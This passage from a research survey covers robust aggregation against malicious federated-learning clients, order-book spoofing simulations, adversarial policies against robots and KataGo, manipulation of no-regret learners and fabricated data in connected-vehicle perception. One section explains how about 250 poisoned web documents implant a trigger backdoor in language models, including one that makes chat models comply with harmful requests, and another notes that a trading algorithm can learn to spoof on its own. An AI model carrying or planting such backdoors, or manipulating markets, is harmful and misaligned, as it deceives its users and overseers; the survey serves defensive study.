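The first defense was to have the server use information from earlier rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that a server can't fully defeat small errors that malicious workers repeat each round if it doesn't track which worker sent which update across rounds. Such a server can't distinguish one worker who is wrong in the same direction 100 times from 100 workers who are each wrong once by chance. However long training continues, an error remains that is proportional to the fraction of corrupt workers and to the variance of honest updates.

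Their remedy is momentum, a running average of updates, which makes a consistent lie easier to detect over many rounds. If each new update has a weight of 10% in the average, the spread of honest reports shrinks to about 23% of its original size, provided the right update changes only slowly. To stay hidden, an attacker then has to shrink the lie to about a quarter of its size, which also reduces the damage.

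Momentum works only if the bad workers stay the same from round to round. If an attacker can act through different workers each time, the lower limit applies to every method, including those with a memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance to prevent this. Momentum is also harder to use with millions of phones, because a phone that takes part once has no history to average.

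### When clients hold different data

Memory doesn't help if honest clients really differ. In a second paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi trained models on MNIST with different digits on different clients. They first used no bad clients and a version of the dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others. They then used the balanced dataset with 25 clients, five of which carried out a "mimic" attack, in which they all copied the updates of one honest client.

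| Rule | Accuracy with no bad clients | Accuracy with five mimics among 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

In the first column, Krum and the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. When the researchers spread the digits evenly over the clients, every rule reached about 98%. The mimic attack is hard to stop because the copied updates come from real data. The only false claim is that five more clients calculated them, so the server receives true information in the wrong proportions, as it does with filtering.

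Centred clipping, which did well in both tests, starts from a guess such as the previous round's result. It limits how far each update can pull the guess towards itself but doesn't discard any update, so every honest client has some influence on the result.

For the other rules, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server divides the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies its robust rule to the averages. Suppose about half of the clients report −1 and the other half +1. The average is about 0, but the median is either −1 or +1. If the server pairs the clients at random, about half of the pairs average 0, a quarter average −1 and a quarter average +1, so the median of these averages is 0.

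Averaging updates in groups can also raise the fraction that is corrupted. If ten of 100 clients are bad and the server averages the updates in pairs, up to ten of the 50 averages can be corrupted, which raises the fraction from 10% to as much as 20%. With groups of five, half of the 20 averages could be corrupted, which is too many for any of these rules.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) replaces the random groups with nearest-neighbour mixing. If the server allows for *f* bad clients among *n*, it replaces each update with the average of the *n* − *f* updates closest to it, including itself. Take 100 honest clients, 50 with updates at −1 and 50 at +1, with *f* = 10. The server averages each update at +1 with the other 49 at +1 and 40 at −1, which gives 0.11. The updates at −1 become −0.11 in the same way, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.22. Mixing keeps the number of bad updates at *f*.

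Bucketing doesn't guarantee this in every round, because similar clients may end up in the same groups by chance. *Fixing by Mixing* argues that attackers have their best opportunity in those rounds. In its experiments, mixing consistently estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing.

Neither method preserves information from a minority that is no larger than the number of bad clients the server allows for. Suppose ten of 100 cars have driven on ice and report 1 for some setting, while the other 90 report 0. The average is 0.1. With *f* = 10, mixing leaves the values of the 90 cars at exactly 0, because each has 90 neighbours that report 0. The median is then 0, and the information about ice is lost. With *f* = 5, the 90 values become 5/95, or about 0.05, so roughly half of the information is kept. With bucketing, the ice affects the median only if more than half of the groups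 contain at least one of the ten cars. This takes groups of about seven, which protect the result only if fewer than one client in 14 is bad.

### Checking updates before combining them

The simplest check is a norm limit. The server measures the length of each update, treated as a list of numbers, and scales it down if it exceeds a maximum τ. This works well against a few attackers but not against many. If 0.1% of the clients are malicious, their updates can contribute at most 0.001τ to the average in a round, but if 20% are, they can contribute 0.2τ in the same direction every round.

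A norm limit also does fairly little harm to honest clients with unusual data. If such a client sends a long update, the server shortens it without changing its direction. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the rules on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients and no attack. Plain averaging, a norm limit and a trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9% because it discards all the updates except one.

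A server can also test each update on a trusted reference set. Fang and colleagues tried removing the updates that most increased the model's error or loss on such a set. Removing updates based on loss worked well against attacks designed for the trimmed mean, but not against those designed for Krum. Like Ruan and colleagues, *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) questions whether a server will have such data. If the reference set contains no icy roads, an honest update about braking on ice will look useless or harmful. The same paper criticises defences that rely on clients to report how much data they have, since a client can report any number.

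Some systems protect privacy by hiding individual updates from the server and revealing only their sum, which makes it harder to check each update. These systems can still enforce a limit by having each client attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its numbers are within the permitted range without revealing them. The proof doesn't establish that the numbers came from real data, so the small shifts in *A Little Is Enough* could pass, as could the update of a client that trained correctly on a misleading selection of its own true examples.

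### How many clients can an attacker control?

These attacks typically assume that the attacker controls 20% or more of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for large services. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million Android devices. At their estimate of about $25 for a suitable device, buying that many would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead build or rent a network of hacked phones, but would have to hide it from security software and keep it up to date with the target app. Someone able to control that many devices, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably take over the server as well.

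They estimate that a realistic attacker could poison the data of at most 0.1% of clients, or take over the software of at most 0.01%. They expect contracts and professional security to make model poisoning very unlikely when the clients are banks or hospitals.

Random selection also protects a large service, because the server uses only a few clients in each round. In one of their simulations, the server chose 50 of 34,000 clients per round for 500 rounds. With 0.01% of the clients compromised (about three), only two or three of the 500 rounds include a compromised client.

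With corruption fractions in this range, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point on all three datasets when the server used a robust rule. A norm limit protected the model about as well as the rules that required more computation. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

The evidence for the paper's more surprising claim, that even plain averaging is highly robust, is weaker. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the handwriting dataset FEMNIST. In the introduction, data poisoning lowers accuracy by 2 points and model poisoning by 10, while a later section gives about 5 and 2. More importantly, the paper scores each attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. It also reports that with plain averaging, a single model-poisoning client stops all further learning once the server selects that client. A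 model that trains well for 300 rounds and is then ruined would therefore still score well. This measure is fair only if the server tests every version and keeps the best one.

Critics of assuming small fractions of malicious clients point to fake clients, which cost much less than hacked phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) puts the cost of a fake client at about $1. In its simulation with 3,400 honest clients and a norm limit, adding 850 fake clients, 20% of the total, cost $850 and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, to 80%. With 30% fake clients, accuracy fell by 17 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues had set such Sybil attacks aside, arguing that a service with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. That advice is reasonable, but their conclusion then depends on those checks working.

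At $1 per fake client, making up 20% of all clients in a service with a billion honest ones would cost $250 million, even if nobody noticed the new accounts. Reaching the same share in a project with a few thousand participants would cost far less. Papers also differ in their judgement of what fraction is realistic. *BadSampler* (2024) lists up to 10% as practical for data poisoning, a hundred times the figure in *Back to the Drawing Board*.

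The argument for simple defences covers only untargeted attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that flipping labels in some clients' data can insert a backdoor despite advanced defences, although label flipping is not useful for an untargeted attack. A backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour on inputs that honest clients rarely or never have, so less honest data counteracts it.

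### Where the defences stand

Attackers and defenders have kept adapting to each other, in what *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) calls an "arms race". *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) reports that coordinated clients can defeat Krum, the trimmed mean and two newer defences, FoolsGold and MUD-HoG. The attacker must control several clients and know which rule the server uses. The paper calls these requirements demanding, since current defences are designed for a single attacker who doesn't collude. However, the theory behind Krum and the trimmed mean has always allowed for colluding agents, and Fang's tailored attack had much the same requirements seven years earlier.

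Researchers can't easily compare defences when each paper picks its own attacks and datasets. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field and found six common flaws in how researchers test defences. About 30% of the surveyed papers used only MNIST, which Khan and colleagues call intrinsically robust, and 40% used simplistic attacks. They retested three representative defences and found that such flaws had led to wrong conclusions about robustness.

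*A Little Is Enough* helps explain why tests on MNIST make defences look stronger than they are. Recognising digits is easy, so honest workers soon send similar updates to the model, and a false update is harder to hide among them. When all the workers shifted their parameters by 1 standard deviation, accuracy fell from 96% to 82% on MNIST, but from 60% to 21% on CIFAR10.

Two benchmarks run many methods under the same conditions to make comparisons fairer. *SoK* (2025) covers poisoning attacks and defences in general, and *BackFed* (2025) covers backdoors.

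No benchmark with simulated clients can settle the dispute about what fraction of clients attackers control, because the researchers choose that fraction. Only records from real services could show it. Researchers also choose how the data differ between simulated clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues divided public datasets at random into uneven parts because, they explain, real federated datasets are proprietary. This gives clients different mixtures of examples, but it may not reproduce the rare and valuable data that a robust rule is most likely to discard.

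Real clients also lose their connections, run old software and join or leave during training. *FedSecurity* (2023) includes one experiment on real edge devices, which is unusual. It also warns that defences can harm honest models when there is no attack, and recommends switching them on only after the server has detected one. Detecting an attack may be difficult in practice, because a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85% without the attack, as researchers would in a simulation.

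### Two hundred and fifty documents

Companies that train language models collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that the corruption fraction, here the share of training text an attacker controls, is fixed at a value such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they should be harder to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and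 also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

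The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. To supply 0.1% of the largest dataset, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length.

The researchers repeated the test in two other settings. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both settings, the number of poisoned examples was again the main factor. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

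Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution by clean text. It probably also matters that a model learns what follows the trigger mostly from documents that contain it. If the trigger is rare enough, the attacker wrote nearly all of those documents. Corrupted documents may therefore make up only 0.00016% of the training data but close to 100% of the documents that contain the trigger.

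This is a problem for defences that are guaranteed to tolerate a fixed fraction of bad data. A method that tolerates 1% would allow 2.6 billion bad tokens in the largest dataset, about 6,000 times as many as the attack used. The attack is well within that limit, but the guarantee typically concerns the model's average error. A model with a backdoor can still meet it, because almost no ordinary text contains the trigger. To prevent the attack, a filter would have to bring the number of poisoned documents below a fixed threshold, but the same filter lets more of them through as the dataset grows and the attacker has more opportunities to add them.

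The result covers a narrow range of behaviour. Producing gibberish and switching languages are easy to learn and measure, but more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in specific situations, might need more poisoned examples. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, so the finding may not extend to much larger ones. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted at this stage survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

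According to Souly and colleagues, defenders have an advantage because the attacker must commit to its documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. In federated learning, the server can inspect the model but not the clients' data.

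## Simulated markets and games

Simulations of markets and games let researchers measure both the damage done by misleading information and how agents react to being misled. Traders and game players can, for instance, stop using the information that misled them. In most tests of federated learning, by contrast, the simulated honest clients follow the same procedure whatever the attacker does.

### False demand in an order book

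Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of the offers that nobody has accepted yet. A buyer posts a bid, the highest price it will pay, and a seller posts an ask, the lowest price it will take. If a new order matches one already in the book, the trade happens at the older order's price. Otherwise the new order waits until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it.

Traders study the order book because it shows how much others want to buy and sell, and at what prices. A spoofer exploits this by posting large orders that it intends to cancel. Large false bids make demand look strong, so other traders raise their prices and the spoofer sells what it already owns for more. US law has banned the practice since 2010.

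Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market with two kinds of ordinary trader. "Zero intelligence" traders set prices from their own estimate of what the security is worth and don't try to learn from the book. "Heuristic belief learning" traders (learners, for short) also use recent orders to estimate the chance that a given price will be accepted. For a bid at price *P*, the estimate is

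*A*/(*A* + *R*),

where *A* counts recent successful bids at *P* or lower plus asks at *P* or lower, and *R* counts rejected bids at *P* or higher. An order that has waited a long time without a trade counts as rejected, and one that has waited less counts as a fraction of a rejection. The learner picks the price with the highest expected gain.

Suppose the best bid in the book is 100 and a learner values the security at 105. At a price of 99 it counts *A* = 6 and *R* = 4, so it estimates a 60% chance of gaining 6, an expected gain of 3.6. At 101 it counts *A* = 8 and *R* = 2, so it estimates an 80% chance of gaining 4, an expected gain of 3.2. It therefore bids 99. If a spoofer then posts a huge bid at 99 and leaves it long enough to count as 20 rejections, the estimated chance at 99 falls to 6/30, or 20%, and the expected gain to 1.2. The expected gain at 101 is still 3.2, so the learner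 bids 101. That becomes the best bid, the spoofer moves its order up to 100, and the next learner faces the same problem at a higher price.

The simulated spoofer keeps a bid for 200 units just below the best bid. The smaller markets have 28 traders and about 12 waiting orders on each side, so the false bid is far larger than all the real bids combined. The false bid never trades, because the other traders trade one unit at a time and the spoofer is assumed to react instantly whenever the best bid changes.

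### The effect on prices and gains

Wang and colleagues varied how much the security's value fluctuates and how accurately traders observe it, which gave nine kinds of market. They ran each one 20,000 times with a spoofer and 20,000 times without, keeping the traders' arrival times, valuations and strategies the same, so any difference between the two sets of runs came from the false orders.

Prices rose in every market that contained learners, and they rose more with 28 traders than with 65. The rise tended to grow when learners were the majority, because each learner's higher bid seemed to confirm what the others believed. When most traders ignored the book, their bids partly corrected the error.

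In markets with 28 traders, learners together lost an average of 184 and the other traders gained 19, for a net loss of about 1% of all gains from trade. With 65 traders, learners lost 238 and the others gained 40, for a net loss of about 0.5%. The spoofer gained little from spoofing. A trader who bought one unit cheaply and later sold it made 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without it in the smaller markets, and 50.5 with it and 46.3 without it in the larger ones. The harm to others was many times the spoofer's gain, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the spoofer kept up its false bids for longer in the runs that measured harm.

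### Whether learning from the book still pays

The traders could then switch between seven versions of the strategy that ignores the book and four versions of the one that learns from it. The researchers searched for equilibria. The table shows some results for 65 traders, whose combined gains could be at most about 43,530. Where the search found several equilibria, the table gives the range or both values.

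| Fluctuation in value, noise in observations | Learners, no spoofer | Learners, with spoofer | Joint gains, no spoofer | Joint gains, with spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Medium, medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| High, low | 37% | 29% or 0% | 42,455 | 41,815 or 39,502 |
| High, high | 89% | 71% | 42,981 | 43,143 |

Learning from the order book is still profitable for many traders in most markets, so spoofing is still profitable too. The largest loss in the table, about 7%, occurs in the equilibrium where traders no longer learn from the book. False orders can't mislead traders who ignore the book, so this loss comes from giving up a useful source of information. In the smaller markets with low fluctuation and low noise, for example, traders who could learn from the book achieved about 99% of the possible gains, compared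 with 92% when none could.

These equilibria are approximate. The traders had only eleven strategies to choose from, and the researchers estimated the 65-trader game from a five-player version. They also couldn't search every combination, so there may be other equilibria.

### Hiding or ignoring part of the book

Exchanges can't easily recognise a spoofer by its cancellations. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on the Nasdaq exchange, half of them within a second. Charging for cancellations would discourage spoofers, but also the honest traders who keep offers open on both sides of the market.

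They tested a different defence, in which the exchange hides the best few prices on each side of the book. The spoofer then has to place its visible orders further from the prices where trades happen, and can't easily see how many real orders protect it from having to buy. Honest learners lose information too, because the hidden orders include real ones. The next table gives the joint gains of 64 ordinary traders when one additional trader can spoof and does so when spoofing is profitable. The values are midpoints of the reported ranges.

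| Price levels hidden | Low fluctuation, high noise | Medium, medium | High fluctuation, low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41,793 | 41,753–41,777 | 41,710 |
| 1 | 41,948 | 41,890–42,033 | 41,192–41,593 |
| 2 | 41,894 | 41,823 | 41,211 |
| 4 | 41,664–41,672 | 38,917–41,769 | 39,680 |

When none of the order book is hidden, the extra trader always spoofs. In the first market, hiding one level stops the spoofing and recovers about a third of what the others had lost to it, though that share is rough because each figure is uncertain by about 100. In the second market, hiding one level stops the spoofing in three of the four equilibria. In the third market, where old orders soon become misleading, hiding even one level costs the traders more than it saves. Hiding four levels there ends the spoofing, but only because nobody learns from the book any more.

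A spoofer could try to discover the hidden prices by placing small test orders. In the simulations, it earned more than its usual profit this way only when it made several attempts per time step, which increased the risk of unwanted trades.

Traders can also protect themselves by ignoring some price levels. Learners did almost as well as before when they ignored the second-best prices, where the false orders usually stood, but lost the most information when they ignored the best bid and ask. When learners could ignore a level, spoofing no longer significantly reduced joint gains. However, the learner has to know which level to ignore, and a spoofer can move its orders. Moving them away from the best bid made spoofing less profitable in the simulation, but *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of trading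 data that found spoofing orders deep in the book.

A third option, bidding slightly above the learned price or asking slightly below it, raised gains with or without a spoofer, but it didn't make learners much harder to mislead unless they also ignored a price level.

### How much depends on the model

The size of these effects depends heavily on what the modelled spoofer can do. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues used a similar market but optimised the price at which the spoofer sells, either by trying many values or by using reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. Both versions made more profit and did more harm than the original spoofer, so the earlier figures are better read as the results of one simple spoofer than as an upper limit. Their spoofer also returned to the market only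 about every 50 time steps, so other traders sometimes accepted its false bids.

Gu and colleagues found that spoofing was much less profitable and did much less harm in liquid markets, where a market maker constantly offers to buy and sell near the estimated value. They note that Martínez-Miranda and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with a different model, in which liquidity helped the spoofer because trades happened faster.

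The direction of the basic effect is more dependable. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market with 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict prices. The fast traders lost money to spoofing, and larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit.

A proof can give exact conditions, but usually for a much simpler market. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) derives conditions under which spoofing can't be profitable in an order book with the same volume at every sell price. Simulations can include traders who arrive at random, learn and change strategies, but they give results only for the settings that researchers try.

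All these spoofers were designed to spoof or had false orders among their built-in actions. A trading program might also learn to spoof on its own while seeking profit. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) derives a condition that determines when an algorithm will learn to manipulate the order book.

### True inputs that an opponent produces to mislead

A bid is a fabrication if its owner is certain to cancel it before anyone can accept it, but it is partly a real offer if another trader might accept it first. Other actions are entirely real but chosen for their effect on whoever observes them. The receiver sees exactly what happened and nobody has hidden anything, so checking the input finds no error.

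Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied actions that mislead an opponent in simulated contests between two robots. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.) The victims had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. The researchers then kept each victim's policy fixed and trained a new opponent to beat it, for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim had trained.

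In one contest, a runner has to get past a blocker. The trained adversary never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner often fell over without being touched. To check whether the sight of the adversary caused this, the researchers tested a runner that always saw its opponent in a typical starting position instead of its real one.

| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
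|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Can't see its opponent | 78% | about 1% |

A runner that cannot see its opponent is almost completely protected from the adversary but does much worse against a normal blocker. Traders who ignore the order book are likewise protected from manipulation through it but do worse when no one is manipulating it. An ideal Bayesian agent would never do better with less information, so the runner that can see its opponent evidently misuses what it sees.

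Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so looking unusual doesn't fully explain the adversary's wins. The attack was less reliable in simulated sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match. There, the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two of the three humanoid victims. It did worse still against four-legged robots, possibly because these victims observe fewer joint positions that the adversary can vary.

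Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary no longer played well against a normal blocker. One trained against both did better, but lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first. However, they won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the extra training may have stopped the runner from being misled by what it sees but left it vulnerable to being tripped.

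### A superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In theory, idealised forms of self-play, where a program learns by playing against itself, lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and KataGo didn't learn during the attack.

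The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while passing might still affect the result, and repeated the attack. The second adversary instead lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it.

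| Adversary | KataGo version | Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (early pass) | Original | No search | 99.9% |
| Second (ring) | Patched | No search | 100% |
| Second (ring) | Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Second (ring) | Original | 10 million | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching further ahead reduced the weakness but was far from removing it. Both adversaries play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts have copied the ring strategy and beaten several superhuman programs with it, so the attack also works on programs other than KataGo and doesn't require superhuman calculation.

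KataGo had accurate information about the board, and its opponent's moves were all legal, so it makes little sense to look for bad inputs. The remedy has to change how the program responds to accurate inputs and legal moves. This is difficult, and the ring weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

Other remedies reduce playing strength. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a version of KataGo built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that had proved modestly more robust in image recognition. This version reached a superhuman level but trained more slowly than the usual network and played worse with the same computation per move.

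Evidence that a defence works is harder to get than evidence that it fails. A successful adversary proves that an agent is exploitable and gives a lower bound on how much it can lose, but an adversary may fail just because it was badly trained. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots to withstand disturbances, warns that an attacker rewarded only for lowering the robot's score may stop improving, so the robot learns to resist only a weak attacker. It therefore also rewards the attacker directly for making the robot fail in unsafe ways.

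### Playing against an agent that keeps learning

The Go and robot victims had fixed strategies, but an opponent can also mislead an agent that updates its strategy after every round, because the agent learns from the opponent's moves. Game theorists study this using regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by always playing its best single action. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the opponent does.

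That guarantee doesn't prevent manipulation. In the following game, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays X | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Y | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn per round if it announces its strategy and the learner plays its best response. Here that value is 0. The opponent profits only when it plays Y and the learner plays C, but if it announces Y for more than half the rounds, the learner prefers B. If it announces X for more than half, the opponent loses on average when the learner plays C.

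Now suppose the opponent announces nothing, and the learner always plays the action with the best record so far, as many no-regret rules roughly do. The opponent plays X for 500 rounds. A's record rises to +50, B's falls to −500 and C's stays at 0, so the learner plays A. The opponent then plays Y for 500 rounds. After about 50 of them, A's record has fallen to 0 and the learner switches to C. It plays C for the remaining 450 rounds, because B needs all 500 to recover its earlier losses. The opponent earns about 900, or 0.9 per round, in a game with a Stackelberg value of 0.

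The learner earns about 0 in total. Always playing A would have earned it −450, and always playing B or C would have earned 0, so it has no regret. But if it had played B every time it played C, it would have earned 450 more. Swap regret counts what the learner could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), by Deng, Schneider and Sivan, proves that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. If the learner has only two actions, the same limit holds for any no-regret rule. The learner doesn't need to know the opponent's aims, unlike the rational receivers in the models of disclosure and persuasion.

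The cap still lets the opponent earn as much as it could have by committing openly to a strategy (its Stackelberg value). The cap can also take a long time to apply. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the opponent's payoff approaches the Stackelberg value very slowly.

The result also covers only games in which both sides know the payoffs and neither has private information. Suppliers usually know something the receiver doesn't, and learners then need a stronger guarantee. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low linear swap regret is necessary in such games. If a learning rule lacks it, there is some game in which the opponent's total gain above the Stackelberg value grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

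## Tests with vehicles and robots that share data

A car can often check another car's report by scanning the same piece of road, whereas a trader can't measure how much other traders really want to buy. Tests with connected vehicles therefore show how much an agent gains from being able to observe for itself what another agent reports.

Cars share sensor data because a single car can't see through a lorry and sees distant objects poorly. Most of these tests use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. In collaborative perception, nearby cars exchange such data, and each car combines what it receives with its own readings to work out where other road users are. Cars can send the data in three forms:

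- **Raw readings.** The cars send their point clouds, which keeps the most detail but takes the most bandwidth.
- **Learned features.** A neural network turns each car's readings into a grid of numbers, and the cars send these grids before deciding what objects are there. This takes less bandwidth and still keeps much of the detail.
- **Detected objects.** Each car sends only a list of boxes that mark the objects it has found.

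### Inventing and removing vehicles

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested what one dishonest participant can do. Their attacker controls a car in the group with a valid identity, so it can sign and send any data. The attacker knows the detection model because every participant installs a copy. It can't alter other cars' messages, and it has to prepare its data before it sees their current scans.

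The researchers simulated 300 scenes in which the attacker tried to invent a vehicle and 300 in which it tried to remove a real one. Each scene had three to five connected cars, and the target was within 30 metres of the victim. The last two columns of the table show how often the check described below caught the attack.

| What the cars share | Invention works | Removal works | Check catches invention | Check catches removal |
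|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 86% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| Learned features | 90% | 99% | 83% | 84% |
| Detected objects | 99% | 0.3% | 81% | not tested |

The test for invention was lenient, since any detected box that overlapped the chosen spot counted as a success.

Removing a vehicle from lists of detected objects almost never worked, because the adversary only left the vehicle off its own list and another car usually reported it. This is the only case of pure filtering in the table. To remove a vehicle from combined readings or features, the adversary had to send false data that outweighed the honest data, so it used fabrication to hide something true from the victim.

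### Comparing free and occupied space

Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose a check in which each car maps its surroundings and marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. It sends this map to the other cars along with its sensor data. The receiving car looks for places that one car marks as free and another as occupied, then merges the maps, trusting its own where they conflict. Finally, it compares the merged map with the objects it has detected. A vehicle detected on free road is probably fake, and an occupied patch of road with no detected vehicle suggests that a real one has been hidden.

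Both attacks leave the same kind of contradiction, which explains why the check caught removed objects about as often as invented ones. (The paper's abstract gives an overall detection rate of 91.5%, higher than the rate for any of these attacks in its table of results.) When the researchers also counted ordinary mistakes by the detection software, the check found 80 to 85% of the objects that weren't really there, but only 38 to 43% of the real ones that were missing. Many of the missing objects were too far away for the maps to cover.

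Reports from different cars can be compared because a patch of road can't be both empty and occupied at the same moment, whereas two customers can honestly disagree about a product. Each car also uses its own sensor, so a fault in one doesn't normally affect the others.

Checking whether one car's data obey physics is much less useful than comparing data between cars, because an adversary can calculate what a real sensor would have recorded but can't change what the honest cars see. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tried an older single-car check, which looks for laser points that a solid object should have blocked. It caught 78% of their attacks on raw readings. When they made the false points obey the rule completely, the check did little better than guessing, and the attack still worked more than 70% of the time.

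Maps from honest vehicles also differ slightly. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between two scans a tenth of a second apart, so one vehicle's map may show it where another's shows free road. The check corrects for this by using each object's measured path to estimate its position at a common time. In a test with added timing errors, this correction raised the share of false objects detected from 35% to 60%, and the share of missing objects detected from 15% to 40%. The check is also less reliable for small objects, with false alarms rising by about 12 percentage points for pedestrians. The whole check took 92 milliseconds, just under the tenth of a second between scans.

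The comparison fails if no honest car can see the spot. This was rare in the simulated scenes, because the honest maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. But those scenes had several connected cars. If the adversary's car is the only other one sharing data, the victim has only its own view to compare against.

Suppose only the adversary can see the area behind a parked van. If a child is there and the adversary doesn't report it, the area stays unknown on the victim's map, and the victim has the same information it would have without sharing. This is still dangerous if the victim drives faster because it relies on shared warnings. If the adversary reports a child when none is there, the victim brakes for no reason. Comparing views can't expose either attack, because no other vehicle can see the area.

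### Recordings from real cars

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars in eight scenes at Mcity, a test site built to resemble a town. They added the attacks to the recordings afterwards and ran Baidu's Apollo driving software on some of the results. These tests use real sensor noise and radio links, but nobody drove a car while it was under attack.

In one scene, the victim is turning right and the adversary invents a vehicle about to cross its path. With raw readings, the false vehicle appeared in 76% of scans over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the car to let it pass. In another scene, the victim is pulling out of a parking space and the adversary hides a vehicle approaching from behind. The attack worked for the first 45 scans and failed in the last five, but by then it was too late and Apollo reported a collision.

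The map comparison detected the removal 2.1 seconds before the potential collision. In the right-turn scene, the victim couldn't see the place where the false vehicle appeared, but a third car could see that the place was empty. Eight scenes are too few to estimate a detection rate. They mainly show that the attacks and the check also work on real sensor data.

### Small shifts of real vehicles

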